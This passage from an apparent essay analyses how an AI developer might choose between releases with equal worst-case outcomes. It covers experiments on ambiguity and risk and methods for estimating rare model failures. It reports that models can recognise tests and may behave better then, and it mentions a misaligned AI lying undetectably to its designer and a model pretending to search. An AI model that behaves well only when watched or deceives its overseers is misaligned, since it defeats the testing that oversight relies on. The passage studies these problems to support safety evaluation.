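which is the same weighted average with m in place of the weight. The restricted design in the table would beat shutting the AI out as long as m was below 3/4. Even a designer who followed maxmin expected utility could then rely on the AI, with only a rough upper limit on the probability that it was hostile.

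Fudenberg and Liang don't use a probability of misalignment, so the probability tie-breaker can't be applied in their model. The designer's limits change how much harm a misaligned AI can do, but not how likely it is to be misaligned. If two designs have the same worst-case payoff, any positive weight on the best case favours the one with the better best case. This resembles MINthenMAX, with expected payoffs in place of payoffs. The frontier leaves out a weight of exactly 1 on the worst case because a designer who looked only at the worst case could be indifferent between a good design and one that it dominates.

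The model also shows how a designer can avoid some ties. In an earlier draft of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), the AI reports how the data relate to success and the designer decides whom to treat. In one example, the treatment works for 40 per cent of patients, and the data divide patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. A misaligned AI could claim that the treatment works for two thirds of the larger group and none of the smaller one. This fits the known average of 40 per cent, so the designer can't detect the lie and treats the whole larger group, even if the treatment works for none of them. The worst-case payoff is −0.6. In the 2026 version, the designer could fix the share of patients treated at 40 per cent, which would raise the worst-case payoff to −0.4.

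The earlier draft also describes a way to limit how many people the AI can affect. If the treatment works for only 25 per cent of patients, and the data can only separate 1 per cent of patients from the rest, a misaligned AI can cause wrongful treatment of at most 1 per cent, because it can't plausibly claim that most of the other 99 per cent need treatment. Narrower use therefore has a milder worst case, and maximin can choose it without a tie-breaker. The same would be true of an AI model whose main danger was bad advice to each user, because fewer users would mean less harm. Releases A and B, however, tie because their main danger is a single severe incident.

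## What do people choose when the worst payoffs are equal?

Economists and psychologists have for decades asked people to choose between options with equally bad worst outcomes, usually without describing the choices that way. In a typical experiment, a subject chooses between two bets that each pay either a prize or nothing. Maximin ranks the bets equally because both can pay nothing, so the choice shows how the subject breaks the tie.

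The prizes in these experiments are small, and the worst outcome is usually winning nothing. The results can't settle how a developer ought to treat a catastrophe, because people may behave differently when much more is at stake, and a common preference can still be a mistake. But they help show whether people naturally reason the way maximin and the probability tie-breaker require.

### Ellsberg's urns

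In Ellsberg's two-urn thought experiment, many people would rather bet on the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on the one with an unknown mix, whichever colour they bet on. Every bet pays $100 if the chosen colour comes out and nothing if it doesn't, so all the bets have the same worst payoff and the same best payoff.

The probability tie-breaker doesn't directly favour either urn. A bet on the known urn has a 50 per cent probability of paying nothing, while for the unknown urn that probability could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The midpoint of that range is also 50 per cent, but the probability could be as high as 100 per cent, so people who prefer the known urn are choosing as maxmin expected utility recommends.

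The preference is common but far from universal. In 39 such experiments reviewed by Oechssler and Roomets, slightly more than half of subjects, on average, were averse to ambiguity (cited in Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023, *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*).

Some of those subjects may have distrusted the experimenter. Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2008), in *The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity*, point out that anyone who thinks the experimenter wants to save money will naturally wonder whether the unknown urn is rigged. A subject who suspects this has reason to avoid the urn, because they believe a bet on it is more likely to pay nothing. They are applying the probability tie-breaker to a single estimate rather than responding to ambiguity.

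### Betting on the known urn when it is worse

Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether the standard theories of ambiguity explain the preference for known odds. They used two urns, one with 49 white and 51 red balls and the other with 100 green and yellow balls in an undisclosed mix. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow, and a winning bet paid $10.

Before the bet, the experimenters drew two balls from the unknown urn, putting the first back before drawing the second. Subjects had to decide in advance how they would bet after each possible result: two greens, green then yellow, yellow then green, or two yellows. Green then yellow is exactly as probable as yellow then green, whatever the mix in the urn. Someone who bets on green after the first of these two results and on yellow after the second will therefore win half the time when the result is mixed, while a bet on white wins only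 49 per cent of the time. Betting on white after both mixed results is worse for every mix unless all the balls in the unknown urn are the same colour, in which case it makes no difference.

Even so, 17 of the 27 subjects planned to bet on white after both mixed results, and one more chose a different plan that was also dominated. These 18 make up 67 per cent of the subjects, about the same share as avoid the unknown urn in ordinary versions of the experiment, although with so few subjects the true share could be anywhere from 46 to 83 per cent. When asked what they would have done without the two draws, 15 of the 17 said they would have bet on white, so the same attitude probably explains both choices.

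Maxmin expected utility can't explain these plans. A person who regards every mix as possible could bet on whichever colour came out first, which wins at least half the time whatever the mix. The subjects' most popular plan was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows and on white otherwise, which can win as little as 49.5 per cent of the time. But the mistake cost them little, because not betting on white after mixed results would have raised the chance of winning by at most half a percentage point, which is worth five cents. The experiment shows that many people will give up a few cents for known odds, but not that they would give up much more.

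An earlier experiment by Yang and Yao, which Kuzmics and colleagues describe, bears more directly on the tie-breaker. The subject chooses an urn, and the experimenter draws two balls from it, again with replacement. The subject wins one prize if the first ball is white and another of the same size if the second is red. The known urn holds equal numbers of white and red balls, so the probability of winning nothing, which requires red then white, is 25 per cent. If a share w of the balls in the unknown urn is white, the probability of winning nothing is

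w × (1 − w),

which is never above 25 per cent. Both urns pay one prize on average. Someone who wanted to make the worst outcome less probable could therefore choose the unknown urn without knowing anything about the mix. But between 27 and 52 per cent of subjects, depending on the version of the experiment, made choices that neither expected utility theory nor the standard theories of ambiguity allow.

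The unknown urn here is like a release that goes badly only in cases where another release would too. The probabilities are uncertain, but the first release is certainly no more likely to go badly than the second. If many people still avoid such an option, they may be reacting to how little they know about it rather than asking whether their ignorance could hurt them.

Another possibility is that people find it hard to work out chances that come in several stages. Halevy gave subjects four boxes, each holding ten chips that could be red or black. The first held five of each colour, and the second was an unknown mix. For the third, a ticket numbered from 0 to 10 determined the number of red chips, and for the fourth, the ticket could only be 0 or 10. The probability of drawing red is one half for each of the first, third and fourth boxes. Halevy found that the people who avoided the unknown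 box were essentially the same people who failed to treat these three boxes as equivalent, but Abdellaoui and colleagues found a much weaker connection in similar experiments.

### The bingo blower

To remove grounds for suspicion, Hey and colleagues replaced the urn with a bingo blower, a glass-sided box in which a fan keeps coloured table-tennis balls in constant motion. Subjects could walk up to it and see every ball, and nobody could control which one came out. With 10 balls, they could count the balls of each colour. With 20 they could do so for only some colours, and with 40 for none. The balls were always 20 per cent pink, 50 per cent blue and 30 per cent yellow.

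The 48 subjects each answered 162 questions. Every question offered two lotteries that assigned a loss of £10, a gain of £10 or a gain of £100 to each colour. The experimenters left out pairs in which one lottery dominated the other. In 108 of the remaining 162 pairs, or two thirds, both lotteries had the same worst payoff. At the end, each subject drew a numbered ticket to select one question and played the lottery they had chosen in it. A £10 fee for taking part covered the possible loss.

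Hey and colleagues fitted 12 theories to each subject's answers. Different theories suited different people, and the theory that best fitted a subject's earlier answers often wasn't the best at predicting the rest. Two subjects' answers matched maximax exactly, but no one's matched maximin exactly. In the 2008 version, the two most successful theories add up the payoffs, weighted by something like their probabilities. Expected utility, maxmin expected utility, maximin and maximax came next, roughly level with one another. In the 2010 journal version, maxmin expected utility, its optimistic counterpart and α-maxmin came out best. Both versions conclude that people facing a hard problem try to simplify it.

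None of the 12 theories combined maximin with the probability tie-breaker. The maximin model broke ties as leximin does, by comparing the second-worst payoffs and then the best. It therefore treated a £10 loss on blue, which covered half the balls, the same as a £10 loss on pink, which covered a fifth. The analysis would not have identified any subjects who chose the lottery with the better worst payoff and, in a tie, the one less likely to yield that payoff.

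### Dividing a budget between known and unknown odds

Ahn and colleagues had 154 subjects at two Californian universities divide a budget between three accounts in each of 50 rounds. Each account paid out in a different one of three possible states, and the accounts' prices changed from round to round. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of one third, but they knew only the combined probability of the other two, which was two thirds.

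A subject could avoid ambiguity by holding equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts. Holding equal amounts in all three would also make the worst payoff as high as possible, since the payoff would be the same in every state. One subject stayed close to equal amounts in all three throughout, as maximin recommends. Another nearly always held equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts but a different amount in the third.

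*Ever since Ellsberg* uses these data, which Ahn and colleagues published in 2014, to compare two models. The first is a form of α-maxmin. If x₂ is the payoff in the state with the known probability, it values a portfolio at

⅔ × α × u(lower uncertain payoff) + ⅓ × u(x₂) + ⅔ × (1 − α) × u(higher uncertain payoff),

where u is the utility of a payoff. At an α of ½, the subject in effect gives every state a probability of one third. A higher α puts more weight on the worse of the two uncertain states. In the second model, the subject treats all three states as equally probable and never prefers a stochastically dominated portfolio, but doesn't have to maximise expected utility.

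The first model fit 42.9 per cent of subjects better, the second fit 44.8 per cent better, and the two fit the rest equally well. In the first model, the best-fitting values of α clustered just above ½, which indicates only mild aversion to ambiguity. Only 20 of the 154 subjects were perfectly consistent, meaning that a single utility function of some kind could explain all their choices. But subjects were about as consistent as the 168 people in a parallel experiment, who knew all three probabilities.

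Suppose, as before, that the probability of an incident is 3 to 5 per cent under release A and 0 to 7 per cent under release B. With equal payoffs for success, α-maxmin switches from B to A when α rises above 0.6. If the subjects' values of α carried over to choices between releases, a typical subject, with an α just above ½, would choose B.

The experiment can't separate a person's caution from the range of probabilities they have in mind, so a subject whose choices look mildly cautious may be extremely cautious about a narrow range. For example, a subject who thinks any split of the two thirds is possible and has an α of ¾ will make the same choices as one who thinks each uncertain state has a probability between one sixth and one half and has an α of 1. The second subject follows maxmin expected utility and would choose release A if they accepted the developer's ranges.

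The payment method may also have hidden some ambiguity aversion. Like the bingo blower experiment, this one paid for a single decision chosen at random, which lets a subject hedge, for instance by betting on red in one question and black in another. *Ever since Ellsberg* cites a finding by Baillon, Halevy and Li that this method roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion in an Ellsberg experiment. The problem is probably smaller with 50 different budgets, because coordinating choices across them would be hard.

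A more basic limitation is that these experiments mostly concern gains and moderate probabilities. We can't infer from someone's reluctance to bet on an urn with unknown contents at roughly even odds how they would treat a severe loss with a probability somewhere between 1 and 5 per cent.

### When people know the probabilities

The clearest evidence about the tie-breaker comes from experiments with known probabilities. The psychologists Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, gave 41 students at the University of Linz four choices in which both options could pay nothing. In each one, the option less likely to pay nothing also had the smaller prize. They also discuss results from older experiments by Kahneman and Tversky that have the same structure:

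| Option less likely to pay nothing | Other option | Probability of nothing | Share choosing the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of €500 | 10% chance of €2,500 | 50% or 90% | 88% |
| 90% chance of €220 | 40% chance of €500 | 10% or 60% | 80% |
| 50% chance of €5,000 | 10% chance of €25,000 | 50% or 90% | 73% |
| 90% chance of €2,200 | 40% chance of €5,000 | 10% or 60% | 83% |
| 90% chance of 3,000 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 10% or 55% | 86% |
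| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 75% or 80% | 35% |
| 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 99.8% or 99.9% | 27% |

The probability tie-breaker picks the first option in every row. Large majorities also chose that option in the first five rows, where the probabilities of winning nothing differ by at least 40 percentage points. In the last two rows, where the difference is 5 points or a tenth of a point, most people chose the bigger prize.

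The first five rows are weaker evidence for the tie-breaker than they look. The two options in each row have almost the same expected value, so choosing the safer one loses almost nothing on average. Anyone with ordinary risk aversion, who values the second €1,000 less than the first, would make the same choices without giving the worst outcome any special priority.

Ordinary risk aversion, however, can't explain the whole table. The last row offers the same prizes as the fifth, but with both chances of winning divided by 450. Under expected utility theory, dividing both chances by the same number can't change which option is better, yet the majority switched from the smaller prize to the larger one. The tie-breaker can't explain the switch either. Many people seem to care about a difference in the probability of the worst outcome only when the difference is large enough to notice.

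Ignoring small differences can lead people in a circle. Tversky tested this in 1969 with five gambles that could all pay nothing:

| Gamble | Prize | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 29% |
| B | $4.75 | 33% |
| C | $4.50 | 38% |
| D | $4.25 | 42% |
| E | $4.00 | 46% |

When subjects chose between neighbours in the table, 65 to 75 per cent of choices went to the larger prize, even though it was 4 or 5 percentage points more likely to pay nothing. When they chose between A and E, whose chances of paying nothing differed by 17 points, 63 per cent of choices went to E. The majority therefore preferred A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to A. Treating nearly equal worst payoffs as tied can lead a developer into the same kind of cycle. In this experiment the worst payoffs were exactly equal, and the cycle came from treating nearly equal probabilities as equal.

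### The priority heuristic

Brandstätter and colleagues proposed a simple procedure to explain such choices. For two options that each have two possible outcomes, none of them losses, their *priority heuristic* works as follows:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the option with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the option whose minimum gain is less probable.
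3. Otherwise, choose the option with the higher maximum gain.

The threshold in the first step is rounded to a convenient number such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50. For options with more than two outcomes, a fourth step compares the probabilities of the maximum gains.

The first step is maximin with a margin for near-ties, the second is the probability tie-breaker with a minimum difference, and the third is the tie-breaker in MINthenMAX. Brandstätter and colleagues chose this order partly because, in their four Linz problems, an average of 81 per cent of students chose the option less likely to pay nothing over the one with the larger prize.

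The heuristic accounts for every majority choice in the table of seven problems. The difference in probability is large enough to decide the first five, and the larger prize decides the last two. The heuristic also predicts Tversky's cycle and the usual answers to the Allais paradox. In the first Allais choice, one option is a certain million, so the minimum gains differ by enough to decide it. In the second, both options can pay nothing, with probabilities of 89 and 90 per cent. These are too close to decide the choice, so the larger prize decides it.

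When all the outcomes are losses, the heuristic instead starts by comparing each option's smallest possible loss, which is its best outcome, and favours the option where that loss is lower. If the smallest losses are too close, it favours the option more likely to lead to its smallest loss. It compares the largest losses only if those probabilities are also too close. Suppose one plan usually loses 20 but has a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, and another usually loses 10 but has a 25 per cent chance of losing 100. The smallest losses differ by a tenth of the largest loss, which is enough to decide the choice, so the heuristic selects the second plan regardless of the fact that its worst outcome is two and a half times as probable.

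Whether people act on the worst case may depend on whether they think of the outcomes as gains or losses. In a study by Rachlinski, law students imagined being on one side of a lawsuit. Plaintiffs could accept $200,000 or go to trial for an even chance of $400,000, while defendants could pay $200,000 or go to trial and face an even chance of losing $400,000. Most plaintiffs took the settlement, which has the better worst payoff, but most defendants chose the trial, which has the worse one. A developer might describe the same incident as a loss compared with today or as a smaller gain than it hoped for, although the incident would be no less harmful.

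### Would the heuristic notice 1 per cent against 4 per cent?

Releases A and B can each end in a severe incident (a loss of 100) or a gain of 10. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (Fisher, Larue and Schmidt, 2025) formally sets out the priority heuristic for such mixed outcomes. The first step compares the worst payoffs, which are equal here. The second step compares their probabilities. If a severe incident has a probability of 1 per cent under A and 4 per cent under B, the difference of 3 points is too small to decide the choice. The maximum payoffs are also equal, so under the heuristic the choice is a guess.

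Brandstätter and colleagues would not apply it to that choice, because A stochastically dominates B and they exclude such cases. They also exclude easy choices, in which the expected values are very different, which Fisher and colleagues take to mean that one is more than twice the other. If B's success is worth more, the choice falls within the heuristic's intended range. With A's probability of an incident still at 1 per cent and its success worth +10, the results are:

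| Probability of an incident under B | Payoff if B succeeds | Priority heuristic | Probability tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +10 | Guess (outside its intended range) | A |
| 4% | +20 | B | A |
| 12% | +20 | A | A |

In the second row, the heuristic picks B because its maximum payoff is higher, as MINthenMAX would. It would still pick B if the two probabilities were 0.01 per cent and 9 per cent. It uses only the difference between the probabilities, so if both are below 10 per cent it never counts one release as safer, even if an incident is hundreds of times as likely under the other. A rule like this would be useless for comparing rare disasters, where all the probabilities are small.

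In the problems where most people ignored a small difference, they knew that the worst outcome, winning nothing, was very likely under both options. Choosing between two small risks of disaster is quite different, so the experiments don't show that people are that indifferent to small risks.

Other results suggest that a small chance of a bad outcome can matter a great deal. Brandstätter and colleagues report figures from Tversky and Fox on the sure amount people consider as good as a gamble. For a 95 per cent chance of winning $100, the median was $78, so a 5 per cent chance of getting nothing took $22 off the value of the prize. People considered a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 as bad as a certain loss of $8, although the average loss is only $5. These figures compare a 5 per cent risk with no risk, and removing the last few points of risk may matter more to people than reducing it from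 4 to 1 per cent.

### How well the heuristic predicts choices

Brandstätter and colleagues used the heuristic to predict which option the majority had chosen in problems designed by other researchers. It was right in all 14 problems from an early paper by Kahneman and Tversky, while cumulative prospect theory, the revised version of prospect theory, was right in 64 per cent on average. In 90 problems with five outcomes per option, the heuristic was right 87 per cent of the time and cumulative prospect theory 73 per cent on average. In 56 problems derived from people's valuations of gambles, the figures were 89 and 79 per cent.

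They also tried a simpler rule that chooses the option whose worst payoff is less probable, without first comparing how bad the worst payoffs are. In the early Kahneman and Tversky problems, both this rule and maximin on its own predicted majority choices little better than chance. A rule that uses worst payoffs and their probabilities seems to need some kind of order and threshold to predict those choices.

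But a rule can predict what the majority chooses without describing how anyone makes the choice. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, cite work by Glöckner and Pachur, who found that cumulative prospect theory was better at predicting individuals' choices. The comparisons may also have put the rival theories at a disadvantage, because Brandstätter and colleagues used parameters fitted to other sets of problems. Fisher and colleagues report that the rivals performed about as well as the heuristic, or better, once researchers had estimated their parameters properly.

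Hilbig tested whether people decide based on a single reason. If they do, the time they take shouldn't depend on how many other reasons favour the same option. According to Fisher and colleagues, Hilbig found that it does, which suggests that people take in information a single-reason heuristic would ignore.

Pachur and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the heuristic, studied the process more directly by hiding the payoffs and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recording which boxes people opened. In the first experiment, people opened the boxes in an order that fitted the heuristic better than it fitted a model in which people work out the value of each option separately. But neither model correctly predicted how often people looked at each piece of information. In the second experiment, people seemed to rely more on the heuristic in difficult problems and to make more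 trade-offs in easy ones. Pachur and colleagues suggest that people use different strategies for different problems.

Fisher and colleagues tested the heuristic on a two-stage decision. In the original experiment, by Barkan and Busemeyer, 100 subjects had to play a gamble with an even chance of a gain or a loss, then chose whether to play it again. They planned this second choice in advance and made it again once they knew the first result. People often departed from their plans, which the ordinary heuristic can't explain because it compares the same two options both times. Fisher and colleagues extended the heuristic to count first-stage winnings and losses in the final choice. This version could produce changes of plan, but it still underestimated people's willingness to take risks, and a rival model fitted the data much better.

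*Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* (Birnbaum, 2010) presents the most direct challenge to rules that put one consideration absolutely first. Lexicographic semiorders, like the priority heuristic, compare options on one feature at a time and move on to the next when the difference is too small. Birnbaum derived properties that such rules must have, whatever order and thresholds a person uses, and tested them in new experiments.

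One property is that changing a feature by the same amount in both options can't reverse the choice. Birnbaum's example starts with these two gambles:

- a 10 per cent chance of $55, and otherwise $20
- a 10 per cent chance of $95, and otherwise $5

Suppose one gamble offers a 10 per cent chance of $55 and otherwise $20, while a second offers a 10 per cent chance of $95 and otherwise $5. Someone who follows the priority heuristic picks the first because its minimum is $15 higher. They pick it again if the chance of the larger prize rises to 90 per cent in both gambles, because the minimums stay the same. But the expected values change from $23.50 and $14 to $51.50 and $86, so someone who weighs prizes by their probabilities may well switch to the second. In tests of this kind, Birnbaum found that most people responded to probability and payoff in combination.

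Another property is that once the feature with top priority has decided a choice, no change in the others can reverse it. Birnbaum found systematic violations of this as well. Most people also switched their choice when two small advantages were combined, even when neither was enough alone. Very few individuals showed the cycle that the priority heuristic predicts, so majority preferences can be cyclic even when few individuals' preferences are.

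The model that best fitted most individuals takes a weighted average of the payoffs but moves some weight from the best outcome to the worst. With the parameters that Birnbaum took from earlier research, the worse result of an even gamble gets two thirds of the weight. If a gamble pays $100 but has a 1 per cent chance of paying nothing, the worst outcome gets about 36 per cent of the weight, and the gamble is worth about $64. With a 4 per cent chance of nothing, the worst outcome gets about 40 per cent, and the gamble is worth about $60. Unlike the priority heuristic, the model is therefore sensitive to the difference between 1 and 4 per cent. But someone following the model would choose the second gamble over the first if its prize rose above about $107, whereas someone following the probability tie-breaker would refuse it however large the prize became.

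## Can anyone tell which AI deployment is less likely to end in its worst outcome?

The probabilities of a severe incident used so far, such as 1 per cent under release A and 4 per cent under release B, are invented. A real developer would have to estimate them from tests, experience with earlier models or expert judgement, none of which is reliable for very rare events.

### What a clean test record shows

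Suppose a developer runs n independent trials of a model and sees no failures. If each trial has a probability q of failing, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large n, the solution is about 3/n. Three hundred clean trials therefore support a claim that the probability of failure is below 1 per cent. A claim of less than 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials, and less than 1 in a million needs about 3 million.

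These bounds can't show which of two releases is safer. If release A passes 30,000 trials and release B passes 3,000, the upper bounds are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but the difference comes entirely from the amount of testing. Someone who compares upper bounds, as maxmin expected utility in effect does, would pick A, but would switch to B if it passed another 30,000 trials. Equal testing doesn't help much if failures are rare enough. If the true failure rates were 1 and 4 in a million, 30,000 trials of each release would produce no failures about 86 per cent of the time.

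A trial is also much smaller than a release. Developers can't release a model 30,000 times and count the disasters, so they test single prompts or tasks. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of answering a query harmfully will give one harmful answer a day on average if it answers a million queries a day. Testing 30,000 prompts without getting a harmful answer would not rule out a hundred harmful answers a day at that volume.

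### Why tests may not resemble real use

The 3/n bound applies to real use only if the trials are a fair sample of it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give three reasons why ordinary safety tests usually aren't. The tests cover too few kinds of use, testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, and models can often tell that they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean test record may reveal little about how it behaves in real use.

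Williams and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by simulating deployment. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They then measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared that with how often each kind occurred after release.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common 84 per cent of the time, counting only kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For kinds involving disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92 per cent of the time. The difficult prompts that OpenAI uses in launch decisions cover only those kinds, and predictions based on them were right 54 per cent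 of the time, little better than chance. The simulation's typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to detect a fourfold difference between two releases.

Some estimates were much less accurate. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed.

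More importantly for severe incidents, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including one.

A developer could adapt the method to releases A and B by replaying conversations with past vetted customers for A and with the general public for B. But past conversations can't represent people who will start using the new model because it can do something the old one couldn't. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

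### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Another approach is to measure how close a model comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that usually gets a refusal might get a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, p, and convert it into a score,

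ψ = −log(−log p).

Jones and colleagues use a small test to estimate how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. They fit a line to the test's ten highest danger scores and extend it. They do this because, among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

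They also tested whether such forecasts could choose between two options, by predicting which of two AI models would write the single most dangerous prompt for a given amount of computing. The forecasts were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always giving the more common answer. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79 per cent.

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test and the deployment contained the same kinds of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that when a small test misses a rare but dangerous kind, the line can describe only the other queries, making the forecast too low. On real prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the worst risk for all 11 language models they tried. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too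 low. A developer who used queries from vetted customers to forecast the danger of release B could easily make this mistake, because B's extra danger comes from people outside that group.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In two small test settings, this training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 and also made the worst failures less likely. Nobody has yet shown that the method would work for the disasters that matter most here.

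Angell and colleagues estimate rare failures by making them more common. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample its answers, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as only a thousandth of a failure. With k sampled answers, the estimate is

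(1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model).

This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. The results also show how rare failures can change a safety ranking. With only a few attempts at each of 313 harmful queries, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B. By 10,000 attempts per query the order had reversed, and Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the queries, compared with 64 per cent for Qwen.

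The correction works only if the altered model produces every important kind of failure often enough. Otherwise, the estimate can become very unstable or collapse (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026), even though the altered model fails more often overall. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures may also be unsafe, even in a test.

All of these methods estimate how a model responds to a query, and that response is about the same under releases A and B. They can't show how many outsiders will try to cause harm or how far those outsiders will get.

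### When the risk analysis itself is wrong

A developer might instead calculate the risk of each release from a chain of arguments about attackers, safeguards and possible damage. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

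In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

The same formula can shrink the apparent gap between two options. Suppose their calculated risks are 1 and 10 in a million. Each analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent:

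| | Calculated risk, per million | Added by possible error, per million | Total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 10 | about 11 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 10 | about 20 |

The gap has shrunk from tenfold to less than twofold, but Option 1 is still safer by almost the same absolute amount, about 9 in a million. It would therefore still win under the tie-breaker, and it would also have the higher expected payoff if the options were otherwise equal.

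But this relies on the possible errors being equally dangerous. If a flaw in the first analysis would mean a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 1 per cent, the first option's total risk rises to about 21 in a million, making it the more dangerous one. The order reverses at about 1.9 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether misunderstanding the situation would mean a 1 or a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe.

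Flawed analyses are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe a safety argument for a US particle collider that other researchers found to be flawed after the collider had been running for five years, though the corrected argument still gave a risk below one in a trillion per year. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at a later conference put the risk of disaster from the Large Hadron Collider at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake in the argument is surely far greater than that.

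Arguments for the safety of AI systems have less settled science behind them, and some of their assumptions have already failed. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents during testing and paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. If an analysis has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a severe incident when it is wrong, calculated risks of 1 and 4 per cent become 3.9 and 6.6 per cent. These figures are again invented, but they show that possible errors can matter even when the calculated risks aren't tiny.

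Ord and colleagues recommend checking an argument against others that don't rely on the same assumptions. Suppose each option had a second, independent argument for the same calculated risk, also with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Both arguments would then be wrong in only one case in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case were still 1 per cent, possible error would add only 0.01 in a million to each option's total risk, and one total would again be almost ten times the other. For AI releases, independence is hard to achieve because two teams may trust the same tests or miss the same ability in the model. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team try to prove the risk while another assesses it neutrally, and checking whether the analysis correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents.

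A developer can still reasonably estimate probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risk from AI with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. When a decision can't be avoided and doing nothing is itself one of the options, the decision-maker has to use imprecise and disputed expert judgements. To break the tie, it may be enough to judge which release is safer, provided that the errors the developer thinks likely wouldn't reverse that judgement.

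### Probabilities and thresholds in developers' policies

The leading developers mostly base release decisions on what a model can do and how well safeguards work. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it judges the risks "sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI assesses how likely severe harm is with safeguards in place, but "sufficiently minimized" is not a number that can be compared across two releases. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

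Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy also tied safeguards to levels of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026 and now publishes regular reports on catastrophic risk. It lists version 3.4, in force since July 2026, as current.

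Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses likelihood in words in its section headings. For example, it calls it "very unlikely" that the models covered have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Phrases like this don't distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 4 per cent chance, since many people would call both very unlikely.

System cards are the safety documents that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's include percentages that show how often a model fails on difficult prompts, which were chosen because they caused trouble before. These percentages don't estimate how often the model will fail in real use or how likely a severe incident is. Williams and colleagues propose adding predicted rates of misbehaviour to system cards, so that outsiders can check the predictions after release.

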